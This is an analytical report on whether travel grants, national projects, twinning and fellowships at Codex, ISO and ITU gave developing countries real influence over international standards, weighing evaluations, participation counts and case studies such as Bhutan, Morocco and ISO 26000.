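FAO's older global project on mould in coffee had a more lasting result. It brought together officials, technicians and companies from coffee-producing countries, trained hundreds of trainers, and led to a code of practice on preventing contamination with ochratoxin A, a mould toxin. Codex adopted the code in 2009. As with Bhutan's cardamom, the work concerned an export crop, so companies as well as officials had a reason to take part. But because FAO ran the project, the code is weak evidence that any one producing country gained influence.

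### Working through African regional bodies

Regional organisations might keep expertise alive when a national office loses its staff. The European Commission and the African Union tried this with the Participation of African Nations in Sanitary and Phytosanitary Standard-Setting Organisations (PAN-SPSO) project. Coly (2009), in *PAN-SPSO Project Profile*, puts its budget at €3.855 million, of which the European Commission supplied 87 per cent. The African Union's animal resources and plant health bodies ran the project with seven regional economic communities. It covered Codex, its counterparts for animal and plant health, and the WTO committee on these subjects.

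PAN-SPSO was designed specifically to help African countries shape decisions, by agreeing on common positions, drafting standards and supporting their arguments with science. Slorach and colleagues thought that the European Union gained an advantage in negotiations by coordinating its members' positions, and that other regions would benefit from doing the same. But PAN-SPSO had only just begun when they wrote, so they could only urge others to follow up its results.

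AETS's *Final evaluation of DCI MULTI 2011 280 158* examined how the project's second phase affected the African Union's animal resources bureau and the regional communities, and whether the work continued after the project.

Some of that work has continued under the African Union. Spiked Media's *Sanitary and phytosanitary system aims to harmonise effective measures* reports that an African Union programme supported member states' participation in the Codex Commission's 47th session, in 2024. About 15 years after PAN-SPSO began, the regional institutions evidently remained interested in Codex, but at least some of their members still needed help to take part.

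### Evidence from a larger programme

FAO, WHO, the WTO, the World Bank and the World Organisation for Animal Health jointly set up the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF). By the end of 2024 it had provided $79.3 million for 263 projects and project preparation grants, an average of about $300,000 each (STDF, 2025). The facility mainly helps countries meet existing standards, so its record is better evidence of how long capacity lasts than of who influences the rules.

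Project Economics Consulting's *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2024) covers 2020 to 2024 and draws on interviews with about 130 people, surveys of partners and beneficiaries, detailed studies of three projects, and trade data. The evaluators found that the facility had increased capacity, as shown by its contributions to new laws, strategies and procedures and by better enforcement. Exports of plants, animals and food had also grown faster in the countries and sectors it supported than in the comparison group. But the facility responds to requests, and industries that already expect to export more are probably more likely to ask for help, so some of the difference in growth might have appeared without the grants.

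The evaluators, however, had "some concern" about whether some projects could sustain their results after closing. Few of the projects they covered had been evaluated later, and the facility had only partly succeeded in measuring its own progress. An earlier STDF analysis, of projects completed by 2015, concluded that technical assistance generally had "very limited and intangible effects" unless it formed part of wider structures or processes.

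The WTO commissioned the 2024 evaluation for the facility. The facility's secretariat and members of its working group sent 120 comments on the draft, and the working group helped develop the recommendations. Even so, the evaluation is firmer evidence than the second Codex fund's success stories, because outside evaluators chose the methods and reported weaknesses as well as achievements. But they did not test whether the projects had changed any international standard.

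### How the second fund ran short

FAO and WHO had planned to run the fund for 12 years, until the end of 2027, but in 2024 they suspended the call for new applications. WHO's *Apply!* told eligible countries that there was not enough money to add projects. The fund would concentrate on ongoing projects and those waiting to start, including some it had approved in the eighth application round.

A year later, even this looked difficult. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported that new projects could not start and several active ones had paused. In late 2025, FAO acknowledged that the fund might have to be "restructured, changed, re-thought". The fund still helped run a training event in South Korea that December, and FAO and WHO published a success story about its work in the Maldives in April 2026.

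It is unclear whether the fund has formally closed. Codex Alimentarius says the fund "was fully reliant on donor funding", but the same page also describes the fund's support in the present tense. The page gives no closing date or successor. The fund seems to have wound down for lack of donations, perhaps without a formal decision to end it.

WHO attributed the 2024 suspension to a harder climate for raising money. According to Food Safety News, the United States and Argentina announced in May 2025 that they planned to withdraw support from WHO, so that announcement cannot have started the shortage. Falling donations have also delayed the work of the scientific committees that advise Codex. The joint expert committee on food additives deferred its evaluation of dioxins, and a meeting on veterinary drug residues was postponed. Countries that have learned to produce data may now have to wait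 longer for experts to assess it.

In July 2026 FAO announced an extra $500,000 for the Codex Secretariat, to be spent over two years on committees, publications and digital systems. That would have covered less than two months of the second fund's planned budget. FAO promised developing countries help with implementing standards, which donors are also still funding elsewhere. WTO's *Germany contributes EUR 150,000 to promote safe agricultural trade in developing countries* (2026) reports a contribution to the STDF that will help poorer countries meet international standards.

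### Comparing the two models

The table sets the evidence for the two Codex funds against the ladder of outcomes.

| Outcome | Travel grants, 2004–2015 | National projects, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | A measured rise, but attendance fell in some countries after grants ended | Codex reports greater participation but gives no figures |
| Speaking or commenting | Some progress on national positions by 2009 | Codex reports more national positions but gives no count |
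| Supplying data or proposals | Little progress on scientific input by 2009 | Codex reports more of both; Bhutan proposed a standard |
| Leading a group | No clear effect | Bhutan chaired a drafting group, with India and Nepal as co-chairs |
| Changing the text | No clear effect | Bhutan's proposal produced a draft standard, with several possible causes |

Travel grants have better evidence on attendance, because researchers counted delegations before and after the grants began. The second fund has a stronger case on data and proposals, because it paid for the offices and skills that produce them. Bhutan's experience shows that a small country could use such help to start new work, but one well-documented case among 43 projects is not enough to judge how often the model succeeded.

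Attendance in the Codex nutrition committee is weak evidence about which approach worked better. Low-income countries made up about the same small share of delegations in 2019 as in 2015, but few of the second fund's projects could have finished by 2019, and many may have had priorities other than attendance.

The two funds also operated in different periods, and the pandemic disrupted international meetings during the second fund's period. Many countries received both kinds of help. The second fund could build on the knowledge of people the first had trained. Other donors were paying for travel, laboratories and training throughout. A simple before-and-after comparison would count some of the delayed effects of all this earlier spending as effects of the second fund.

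Paying for travel and building national capacity aren't really substitutes, since a country with a good position still needs someone to defend it. The most useful experiment would have given some countries travel money, others a national project, and a third group both.

The second fund's financial trouble allows a more limited test. Researchers could compare countries that won approval in the eighth round but had to wait for money with countries whose projects went ahead. They could count the substantive comments, proposals and data sets that Codex received from each group before and after the first projects began. Both groups would have passed the same technical assessment, which removes one source of bias, but they would be small, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Researchers could also check whether national committees in the countries with paused projects kept meeting once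 the money stopped.

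## What did ISO's twinning and sponsorship change?

By 2007, ISO's help for developing countries had brought a few of their standards bodies into leadership posts, most often those of large middle-income countries such as Brazil and China. It is much harder to tell whether the help gave anyone influence, because ISO tracked participation and spending rather than changes to the text of standards. The evidence is thinner than for Codex. It comes mainly from one outside study and ISO's own working papers, and most of it covers 1997 to 2007.

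### What the action plans paid for

ISO set up a committee on developing country matters, known as DEVCO, in 1961. Since 2005, ISO's assistance to these countries has followed five successive action plans, the latest for 2026–2030. The last of the first plan's five objectives was for developing countries to take a larger part in technical work and "influence the technical content" of standards (ISO, 2007).

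The plans also aimed to help developing countries meet existing standards. In the first plan, ISO hoped that these countries would adapt their products and services to global requirements. For 2016–2020, ISO argued that their participation would keep its standards relevant worldwide and help these countries reach foreign markets. ISO describes the current plan more generally, as a framework of assistance and training for sustainable development and economic growth.

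Spending on this help, most of it funded by outside donors, nearly tripled from 337,000 Swiss francs in 2004 to 952,000 in 2006. In the year to July 2007, about 2,500 people took part in ISO's courses, seminars and meetings for developing countries, and close to 400 of them received financial support. More than 1,000 of the 2,500 attended seminars on standards that ISO had already published, such as ISO 22000 on food safety management. A food company could use such a seminar to prepare for certification, but it would learn little about how to change the next edition of the standard.

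Some of the training did deal with how standards are written. A three-day regional course covered ISO's procedures, and nearly 40 people had taken an online programme on setting national priorities and taking part in committees. ISO also supplied computers and taught officials to use its electronic voting system.

Sponsored travel to meetings where standards are written was a small part of the total. ISO listed 41 sponsored places for the year, 30 of them at one meeting in Sydney of the group drafting ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility. The other 11 were spread over six committees. Nigeria, for example, had one place at a meeting on water services, and Tunisia had one at a meeting on quality management. The true number was probably a little higher, because the list omits some committees mentioned in ISO's accompanying text. The first Codex fund paid for nearly 200 people a year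 at the time, though Codex has far fewer committees than ISO.

ISO based its programme each year on countries' requests, and complained that it received too few. Like the second Codex fund, this approach favours standards bodies that are already well organised.

### Who was writing ISO standards in 2003

ISO says three-quarters of its members are from developing countries. The share was about the same two decades ago, when 110 of the 146 members were developing countries, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch outlet on sustainable business. ISO also uses the term "developing country" broadly. The first action plan's programmes reached Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both high-income countries.

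An ISO member country has few opportunities to shape a text unless it also joins the relevant committees. In *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, written for the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California, Morikawa and Morrison (2004) counted the participating members (P-members) of all 188 technical committees active in late 2003. They also recorded which regions held the secretariats and chairs.

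| Region | Share of ISO members | Average share of a committee's P-members | Secretariats | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 12% | 48% | 58% | 47% |
| North America | 2% | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Asia | 25% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 15% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Africa | 30% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Central and South America | 14% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Oceania | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
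| Vacant | – | – | 4% | 18% |

Africa and Latin America together had 44 per cent of ISO's members but only about 7 per cent of the P-members in an average committee, and an even smaller share of leadership posts. However, the first column seems to include members that had no vote. North America's three countries made up 2 per cent of all 148 members at the time, but 3 per cent of the 97 with full voting rights. Counting only voting members would probably narrow the gap somewhat.

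The study also groups countries by region rather than income, so Asia's figures include Japan and South Korea as well as Bangladesh. It acknowledges that P-membership is an imperfect measure, since some P-members send nobody to meetings.

Morikawa and Morrison concluded that participation had not improved significantly even though ISO had recognised the problem for more than 40 years. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about participation in 2003. ISO numbers its committees in the order it creates them, so they compared the membership of older and newer committees. This method would not show whether an old committee had gained several African members since it was founded.

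They had better data on changes over time for the committee on environmental management, which writes the ISO 14000 series. Attendance lists from its annual meetings between 1997 and 2003 again showed no clear improvement for developing countries. Africa and Central and South America supplied 31 per cent of the committee's P-members but only about 10 per cent of attendees. North America had 4 per cent of the P-members and 12 per cent of attendees.

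Attendance from a region rose when it hosted the meeting, which suggests that moving meetings can increase participation without travel grants. The lists also show that companies and consultants provided more than half of the delegates from North America, Western Europe and Asia, whereas most delegates from less developed regions worked for standards bodies. Officials from a standards body usually know the procedure well but may lack the technical data that an industry engineer can bring.

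Newer membership figures cannot show whether these gaps have closed. China's leadership positions have multiplied since then, so a new count of posts held by developing countries could show a large increase because of China alone, even if most poorer countries had gained none.

### How twinning works

ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the technical committees, introduced twinning in 2003 as a way for standards bodies to learn by doing. In June 2007 the board and DEVCO drafted guidance that used "twinning" only for shared leadership posts and "partnering" for an arrangement between two ordinary P-members. The pair could be a developed and a developing country or two developing ones.

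| Arrangement | What the less experienced body does | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Between P-members | Takes part in the committee with a partner's help and casts its own vote | It continues as a P-member alone |
| On the chair | Usually supplies a vice-chair with agreed tasks, such as following particular projects | The vice-chair's term runs out |
| On the secretariat | Takes on a growing share of the administration under supervision | It should be able to run a committee, but does not inherit this one |

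Under the draft guidance, a standards body first assesses its capacity to take part. It may need full ISO membership, a national committee to gather views on the subject, companies with a stake in the subject, and money for travel. The body then observes the ISO committee for perhaps a year before becoming a participating member (P-member) with a partner's help. It ends the partnership when it can manage alone, and asks to share a chair or secretariat only after that.

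The body applies by sending a form to ISO's Central Secretariat, which passes the request to the committee or to the partner the applicant has named. The two bodies then negotiate a written agreement on tasks, staff, money, performance measures and duration, and review it every year. Extending a shared leadership post requires the Technical Management Board's approval, to keep the arrangement from becoming a permanent "co-secretariat".

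The guidance does not require either partner to pay for the other, and it rules out any expectation that the less experienced body will support its partner's positions. But no written rule can entirely prevent a dependence that may make a body hesitate to oppose the organisation that trains its staff.

When a twinning arrangement ends, the rules give the experienced partner most of the control. It can keep the secretariat for as long as it likes, and if it gives the post up, its former trainee has to compete for it in an open call. A standards body could therefore complete several years of successful twinning and still have no committee to run, although it could use what it has learned to bid for a different one. The guidance partly offsets this by allowing ISO to favour joint bids when it allocates leadership posts, which gives richer countries a reason to share.

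### Who got a partner

ISO lists 27 arrangements up to mid-2007. Six are between P-members, and nearly all the rest concern chairs or secretariats. Brazil is the less experienced partner in nine of the 27, China in four, and Argentina and Morocco in three each. Every other country appears only once, and none of the countries that can be identified was among the least developed.

The arrangements also covered a narrow range of subjects, with more than half in the committees on quality and environmental management or their subgroups. Counting only full technical committees, developing countries shared five secretariats, two for China and one each for Brazil, Iran and Tunisia. This was a real gain for the countries concerned, especially for Africa and Latin America, which together had held only seven or eight secretariats in 2003. But it left most of ISO's committees unchanged.

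The guidance gives several reasons for the low numbers. Many standards bodies did not know how to start, some got no reply from the richer bodies they approached, and others lacked the basic capacity to take part. ISO also admitted that its work programme had always reflected the needs of the developed world, so a poorer country might see little benefit in helping to run many of its committees.

Through twinning, a country can learn to run a committee on a subject that matters little to its economy, while nobody proposes the standard it needs. DEVCO's advisers recognised this problem and wanted to find ways for developing countries to identify and justify new work of their own.

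### What ISO counted

DEVCO's advisory group used nine indicators to monitor the first action plan. In March 2007 it found that participation by developing countries had been stable since the previous review and the number of twinning arrangements had hardly grown. Some members feared that the weak results reflected problems with the idea of twinning itself.

These results do not show that the plan had failed, because the previous review was only six months earlier and new P-members need time to learn. Still, spending had risen by two-thirds between 2005 and 2006 without any quick effect on participation.

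The advisers also doubted the plan's indicators. The plan had no targets, and changes in the indicators were hard to link to particular activities. The advisers wanted to know how many committee meetings took place in developing countries and how many leadership posts those countries held, but the secretariat first had to find out whether anyone had the data. These figures would not have measured influence over technical content, which was the plan's objective.

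ISO later wrote that its 2016–2020 plan built on the results and lessons of the previous ten years. It evidently considered the programmes worth continuing, but that doesn't show that they changed any clauses in its standards.

### Morocco and the water standards

The most detailed account of what help for an ordinary P-member could achieve is of the partnership between the French and Moroccan standards bodies. The partnership concerned ISO's committee on drinking water and wastewater services, created in late 2001. Supporters of the new standards hoped they would improve water supply in less developed countries.

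Few of those countries were involved at first. Morikawa and Morrison found that 11 of the committee's 21 P-members were from Western Europe and that no P-member from a less developed region attended the first full meeting. France had 26 of the 91 registered delegates, twice as many as any other country. The size of its delegation was a concern because two of the world's largest private water companies were based in France.

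The committee's French chair suggested that each industrialised country sponsor a developing one. France's foreign ministry then paid for three Moroccans to attend a meeting in Ottawa in September 2003, and the two countries' standards bodies signed a formal partnership in July 2004. Over that year Morocco set up a national committee of ministries, water suppliers and other interested groups. In September 2004 it hosted the ISO committee in Rabat, with sponsorship from Moroccan ministries and the national water agency.

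At that meeting the committee created a group on the needs of developing countries and chose Morocco to lead it. The group's role went well beyond attendance, since it could propose changes to definitions and indicators, and it tested the draft standards in Casablanca and Berrechid. Drafters could learn from these trials where an indicator depended on equipment or records that a local supplier did not have.

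The case study in ISO's twinning guidance does not identify a clause that changed as a result, or show how much the grant contributed. France paid for the first trip, which came before most of Morocco's other activity, so the money may well have started the process. But Morocco already had strong reasons to take part. Only 15 per cent of people in its rural areas had permanent access to drinking water, and its water agency had been borrowing from France's development agency since 1992. Those loans could also have made it harder for Morocco to oppose a French proposal.

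### Shared leadership of ISO 26000

ISO 26000 gives organisations guidance on social responsibility, including human rights, labour conditions and the environment. When ISO decided in June 2004 to write the standard, its Technical Management Board required a developed and a developing country to lead the work together. The board chose the standards bodies of Sweden and Brazil from several candidates.

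The two co-secretaries believed that the board picked them partly because they had government and business backing and could afford to run a large secretariat. Sweden had also already hosted an ISO conference on the subject, and Brazil had written a national standard on it. Brazil therefore had money, experience and its own standard before the twinning began, so any influence it had over ISO 26000 might have come from those advantages.

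Jorge Cajazeira, of the Brazilian company Suzano, chaired the working group and handled strategy and politics. The vice-chair, Staffan Söderberg of the Swedish construction company Skanska, handled the technical side. Sweden's Kristina Sandberg had the main responsibility for the secretariat's work. Brazil's Eduardo Campos de São Thiago supported her, ran the secretariat of the chair's advisory group, and represented the leadership on the editing committee.

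Brazil thus held the most visible post, while Sweden had more responsibility for the technical content and daily administration. But São Thiago's place on the editing committee gave Brazil direct access to the text. The co-secretaries reported that neither country had to subsidise the other. They said that differences in language and ways of working caused misunderstandings, and that long distances made urgent problems harder to solve, but they thought these differences helped them understand the group's other experts.

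The six task groups below the main working group also shared posts, and five had at least one leader from a developing country.

| Task group | Leadership |
|---|---|
| 1, funding and stakeholder engagement | Sweden, South Korea, ISO's Central Secretariat |
| 2 | Japan, Thailand, Argentina, Canada |
| 3 | A Canadian research institute, Colombia, ISO's Central Secretariat |
| 4 | South Africa, Japan, Germany, Nigeria |
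| 5 | France, Morocco |
| 6 | Austria, India, Costa Rica |

These posts were spread much more widely than those in ISO as a whole, where Africa and Latin America chaired about 2 per cent of technical committees in 2003. Some went to countries with far fewer resources than Brazil.

Sweden's aid agency, Sida, paid for most of the support programme. It funded about 150 places at seminars on the future standard, along with travel for some of the group's leaders. Before the Sydney meeting in January 2007, 30 sponsored experts from 25 countries attended a two-day workshop on how to increase their impact, then stayed for the working group's five-day session. The workshop prepared them better than a travel grant alone would have, since they could discuss the draft together before facing the other delegates. However, Sweden was also helping to lead the drafting, so the sponsored experts' agreement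 with Swedish positions would be poor evidence of independent influence.

ISO had its own reasons to involve developing countries. Companies and governments could easily have dismissed guidance on labour and human rights written only by rich countries. Developing countries' participation therefore gave the standard legitimacy, whether or not they changed its content. Such participation can also give countries influence, because an organisation that needs a country's approval has a reason to accept some of its proposals.

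The co-secretaries' account covers posts, money and working methods, but does not identify any passage that Brazil or a sponsored expert changed. A final vote could not settle whether they had influence either. Tracing the proposals of the 30 experts in Sydney through later drafts would provide stronger evidence.

### The case for and against twinning

Critics can point out that twinning reached Brazil and China, which had large industries, established standards bodies and money for travel, and might have won leadership posts without a partner. The self-assessment requires much of the same capacity, which puts twinning out of reach for many of the poorest countries. A standards body with two or three technical staff might also do better to have them comment on one important standard than administer a committee.

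Shared posts can also be symbolic. The guidance warns against making vice-chairs symbolic, but one task it suggests for them is organising forums in developing countries to promote the committee's work. That would help spread existing standards without giving the vice-chair any say over new ones. Another suggested task, checking whether drafts meet the needs of developing countries, offers more opportunity to change the text.

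Supporters can reply that helping to run a committee teaches skills that courses and occasional trips do not. If the person who learns these skills goes on to train colleagues, the benefit can outlast the arrangement. The guidance calls on standards bodies to plan for this, but notes that experts often change employers and take their experience with them.

A middle-income country's leadership might also help poorer members. When Brazil and France took over the secretariat of the food committee in 2006, developing countries made up more than half of its P-members, but the committee had not held a full meeting for some time. ISO reported in 2007 that the new secretariat planned to call one soon and that Brazil would draft an action plan for developing countries, drawing on the views of standards bodies and trading partners in its region. A full meeting would at least give poorer members a chance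 to raise their own priorities, whoever held the secretariat.

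## What did ITU's fellowships and regional groups change?

Since 2004 the ITU has expanded its travel grants, training and network of regional groups. Its member states agree that developing countries now participate more in its standards work. They also acknowledged in 2024 that these countries often join in only when a text is ready for approval, much as Slorach and colleagues found at Codex in 2010. The evidence is weaker than for Codex because most of it consists of the ITU's own counts of activities. No independent study or audit seems to have checked whether funded delegates' proposals made it into adopted standards.

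### What Resolution 44 set up

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. Ten study groups write them, on topics that the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly sets every four years. The assembly adopted Resolution 44 in Florianópolis, Brazil, in 2004 and has revised it five times since. The resolution is the basis of the Bridging the Standardization Gap programme. The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, adopted a companion text, Resolution 123.

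The latest version of the ITU's *Resolution 44* (2024) divides the standardization gap into five disparities: in voluntary standards, mandatory technical regulations, testing products against standards, skilled staff, and effective participation in ITU-T. Only the last directly concerns who writes ITU standards. Its action plan has four programmes.

| Programme | Main activities |
|---|---|
| 1. Standards-making | Guidance on making proposals, access to technical information, remote participation |
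| 2. Applying standards | Guidelines on using Recommendations, national standardization secretariats, advice on test laboratories |
| 3. Human resources | Training, fellowships, internships, support for candidates for chair and vice-chair |
| 4. Fundraising | Money from the ITU's budget, governments and companies |

The first programme comes closest to having influence as a goal, since it aims to help developing countries "influence global standards-making discussions by having active roles in ITU-T study groups". The second mostly helps them use standards that others have written. The ITU, like Codex and ISO, therefore funds both purposes under one heading.

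Some of the training is more practical than ISO's seminars on published standards. In 2016 the ITU introduced hands-on sessions that simulate a standards meeting. According to the ITU's current page, *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, it also runs online "contribution clinics" a week or two before written proposals are due, while delegates can still improve them.

Language remains an obstacle because ITU-T works mainly in English, although the ITU has six official languages. ITU-T translates meeting documents by machine and normally provides interpreters only for closing plenary sessions, where study groups make most of their decisions. A French-speaking delegate from Burundi can therefore follow a standard's approval in French but may have to argue about its wording in English.

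### Fellowships for people who write

A fellowship covers either travel or daily living costs, so the delegate's government or employer usually has to pay the rest. The government must approve the application and have met its financial commitments to the ITU, which could exclude some of the poorest members.

ITU fellowships are meant to support more than attendance. The ITU asks applicants about their professional background, language skills, long-term commitment, leadership potential and the contributions they have submitted. It also tries to spread awards fairly across countries, regions and genders. *Bridging the standardization gap between developing and developed countries* (Clark, 2024) quotes Resolution 123, as revised in 2022, on "prioritizing fellowships for those who submit contributions".

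This rule rewards written contributions, not just attendance, because members shape ITU-T standards through them. A member proposes new work in a contribution and fills in a form to justify it. If the study group agrees, it appoints an editor, who keeps the current draft and revises it as more contributions arrive. For example, a regulator that wants a call quality standard to allow for frequent power cuts has to propose wording while the editor is still revising the text, and it needs data from its own operators to do that well. Rewarding contributions gives countries a reason to do this work before they travel to a meeting.

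However, the rule also favours delegates who already know how to contribute, often because they attended earlier meetings. A first-time applicant from a small ministry may have nothing to list. The clinics and newcomer sessions help a little, but a newcomer without a fellowship may only be able to join online.

The quality of contributions matters too. *Bridging the Standardization Gap (BSG)* (Clark, 2026) lists several kinds, from proposals for a new standard to papers supporting someone else's proposal, so a delegate could build up a record of contributions without asking for any change.

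Selecting people who already write also makes the fellowships' effect harder to measure, because these people would probably have contributed more than other applicants anyway. Because the ITU aims to spread awards across regions, it must sometimes turn down a strong applicant from a region that has had its share. If the ITU released its selection records, researchers could measure the effect better by comparing these applicants with equally qualified ones who received fellowships.

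### What the ITU counts

The number of fellowships has grown since the mid-2010s, based on figures from the ITU's *Objective T.2* report for 2016, its 2017 edition, and the ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026).

| Period | Fellowships | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 444 | 111 |
| 2014–2017 | 571 | 143 |
| 2022–2025 | 713 | At least 178 |

The first two periods overlap by three years, so the ITU must have awarded 127 more fellowships in 2017 than in 2013. The last count may begin only in October 2022, which would make the average closer to 220 a year. The first Codex fund supported a similar number of participants, nearly 200 a year, but each ITU fellowship covers only part of the cost.

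Training has also grown. By the end of 2017, more than 400 delegates from some 75 countries had attended just over 20 hands-on sessions. The ITU held 62 training events between 2022 and 2025, and more than 1,000 people took part in 2025 alone. Some people may have attended several events, and many events were online, so the two attendance totals are not strictly comparable.

Developing countries also hold many leadership posts. In 2017 their delegates held 39 per cent of ITU-T chairs and 67 per cent of co-chair and vice-chair posts combined. These shares are not directly comparable with ISO's in 2003, when Africa and Latin America together held about 2 per cent of chairs, because the ITU's category is much broader and includes countries in Asia. The ITU totals also partly reflect its appointment rules, which take regional representation into account. They do not show how many posts went to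 low-income countries.

Figures on contributions are much scarcer. Lara Srivastava, a former head of the programme, told *The New Times* that Africa had 52 written contributions "so far", which made it one of the more active ITU regions, according to tralac, a trade law centre in South Africa. Without the period covered or the totals for other regions, the number is weak evidence of Africa's share of the work.

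The 2026 report describes regional groups as an effective way to get more and better technical inputs from developing countries, and the 2016 report says almost the same. Neither report supports this with a count of contributions before and after a group began. The 2026 account of the fellowship programme also doesn't link its 713 fellowships to proposals or adopted text. Fellows may well have changed some of the 1,225 new or revised Recommendations that ITU-T approved between 2022 and 2025.

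In *Why ITU strives to be the world's most inclusive standardization platform*, ITU official Jamoussi gives two examples: standards on the security of mobile money, an innovation that developing countries led, and on lightweight optical cable, which Nepal has used to connect Everest Base Camp. The cable clearly helped Nepal, but its use there is not evidence that Nepalese delegates shaped the standard. The mobile-money example is more promising, because the countries with the most experience of the service had knowledge the drafters could use.

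Member states have noticed the lack of measurement. In both 2022 and 2024 they asked for indicators that would accurately measure the programme's results. They also asked for a report to the ITU Council on how well the regional groups work.

### How regional groups turn several papers into one

A regional group brings together countries that share an interest in one study group's work. The first groups date from about 1968, long before Resolution 44, but their number has grown quickly in the past decade.

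| Region | Groups listed in 2016 | Groups in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 9 |
| Americas | 3 | 5 |
| Arab states | 3 | 5 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 2 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 2 | 4 |
| Europe | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 27 |

The 2016 report gives a total of 15, but its list adds up to 17.

Clark (2026) explains the method with a diagram of six imaginary countries. They bring four papers to a regional meeting, which is usually held less than two months before the main study group meets. Two countries merge their proposals, others amend a paper and adopt it jointly, and a third text goes forward unchanged with more signatures. The study group then receives three contributions, each backed by two to four countries.

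Small delegations can find mistakes before the main meeting and arrive with allies. A country that cannot send anyone to Geneva may still have its wording in a paper that a neighbour presents, and so help shape decisions.

How much the groups achieve depends partly on how often they meet. They held 62 meetings between 2022 and 2025, on average less than one a year for each group. Six of the 27 belong to the study group on economic and policy issues and five to the one on the Internet of Things and smart cities. Only one, created for Africa in October 2025, belongs to the study group on optical networks, and none belongs to the one on multimedia. This distribution may reflect the countries' priorities, since prices and regulation matter to every telecoms ministry. It may also mean that the countries have less help where the engineering is most specialised.

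The African group attached to Study Group 13, which works on future networks, has 11 contributions listed for the study period that began in 2025, according to the ITU. Burundi submitted a paper on cybercrime in Africa, and Ghana submitted one on shutting down old networks. Another concerns a draft framework for using big data and AI in developing countries. Richer members might not have raised these subjects, so the papers are better evidence of participation than a list of delegates would be. But a paper submitted to a regional group still has to get through the main study group before it can change a standard.

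Attendance at the main groups also remains limited. Study Group 11, which deals with network signalling and counterfeit devices, drew 196 delegates from 42 countries to its July 2026 meeting in Geneva, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026). The ITU has 194 member states, so more than three-quarters of them sent nobody.

### The member states' own verdict

In Resolution 44, member states recognise that developing countries' participation in study groups has gradually increased, but say it is "often limited" to approving and applying finished standards rather than drafting proposals in the working groups. This admission carries more weight than an outside critic's complaint because it comes from the governments that run the ITU.

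The same sentence appears word for word in the ITU's *Resolution 44* (2022). Governments had many opportunities to change it. The ITU's *Resolution 44 proposals side-by-side* (2022) shows that groups of Arab, African, American and former Soviet countries each proposed amendments to the resolution before the 2022 assembly. The African Telecommunication Union's *Proposed modifications to Resolution 44* (2024) includes changes in several places, but none to this sentence. Another proposal submitted to the 2024 assembly also kept the sentence unchanged.

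The unchanged wording shows that governments did not agree on a more favourable verdict in 2024, but participation may still have improved. Delegates often carry old paragraphs forward because reopening them takes time, and the two assemblies were only two and a half years apart. The sentence contains no number, so participation in drafting could have doubled and still have been "often limited". Developing countries also have a reason to keep an admission that supports their requests for money.

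South Africa evidently still saw a problem in January 2026, when it submitted the *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries* to the ITU-T advisory group. The title suggests concern even about the approval stage, where the resolution implies that developing countries are more active. Only registered ITU users can read the paper itself, which illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to trace a country's proposals.

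The negotiations over Resolution 44 are easier to follow because the ITU has published both the African proposal and the text the assembly adopted a month later.

| African proposal, September 2024 | Adopted text, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Increase fellowships for regional and main study group meetings | "Consider" fellowships for study group meetings, within available resources |
| Establish a mentorship programme | Support mentorship efforts |
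| Consider courses at three levels in ITU centres of excellence in developing countries | Consider courses in developing countries, split by skill level, with no mention of the centres |
| Identify developing countries' challenges in collaboration with them | Adopted in the same words |

African governments seem to have changed the resolution, although other regions may have asked for some of the same things. They had less success on money, which was probably harder to agree on than mentoring. The action plan calls for more fellowships, but only "to the extent possible". The changes to the resolution are a good example of decision shaping in the ITU's own rules. A technical Recommendation would also require engineering data, and outsiders would find its drafting harder to follow.

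### Whose proposal is it?

Contributions are a better measure of influence than attendance only if we know whose ideas they contain. Companies can join ITU-T as Sector Members, submit proposals and seek support from governments. A government can also sign a text that a supplier drafted. Either way, counting the countries that back a proposal would overstate how many had shaped it.

In December 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported on leaked ITU documents. The telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and the Chinese government had agreed to supply surveillance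 technology to some of these countries.

Critics saw this as capture, because companies that sell the cameras could write rules specifying features their own products already have. Human rights campaigners objected that the proposals read more like policy recommendations than technical standards, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). A source quoted in Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* thought that African states "tend to go along" with proposals from China and the ITU because they lack resources. On this view, more African signatures would mainly make the companies' text look legitimate.

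The same relationship can also help a small ministry, because the company has engineers, test results and skilled drafters that the ministry may lack. A common standard could also lower a city's costs by letting it buy cameras from one supplier and software from another. Member states openly encourage this kind of help. In Resolution 74, the ITU (2024) argues that participation by leading companies can build skills, competitiveness and innovation in developing countries. Resolution 44 asks companies from developed countries to involve their subsidiaries in developing countries, so this opportunity is not limited to Chinese suppliers.

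The two readings depend on different facts. A city gains from an open standard if several suppliers can meet it, but if only one group of companies can, the city may become more dependent on them. A government that supports surveillance may agree with the text for its own reasons, even if its citizens do not. The capture reading is better supported on who drafted the text, since the proposals came from companies. It is weaker on why governments went along, because a lack of resources can prevent a country from objecting but does not show that it wanted to object.

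Better evidence would come from the changes governments requested. Suppose an African regulator had asked for a limit on how long police could keep images of faces, and the companies had accepted it in return for the regulator's support. The regulator would have influenced the text, even though a company wrote the rest. If the regulator had merely signed the original proposal, it would have had no influence, but the count of contributions would be the same.

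The fellowship rule also has this weakness, because a delegate who needs a record of contributions has a reason to accept a ready-made paper from a supplier. The ITU could ask applicants to state who drafted their papers and who paid for the work. Companies could still help, but selectors could give more credit for proposals based on a country's own data.

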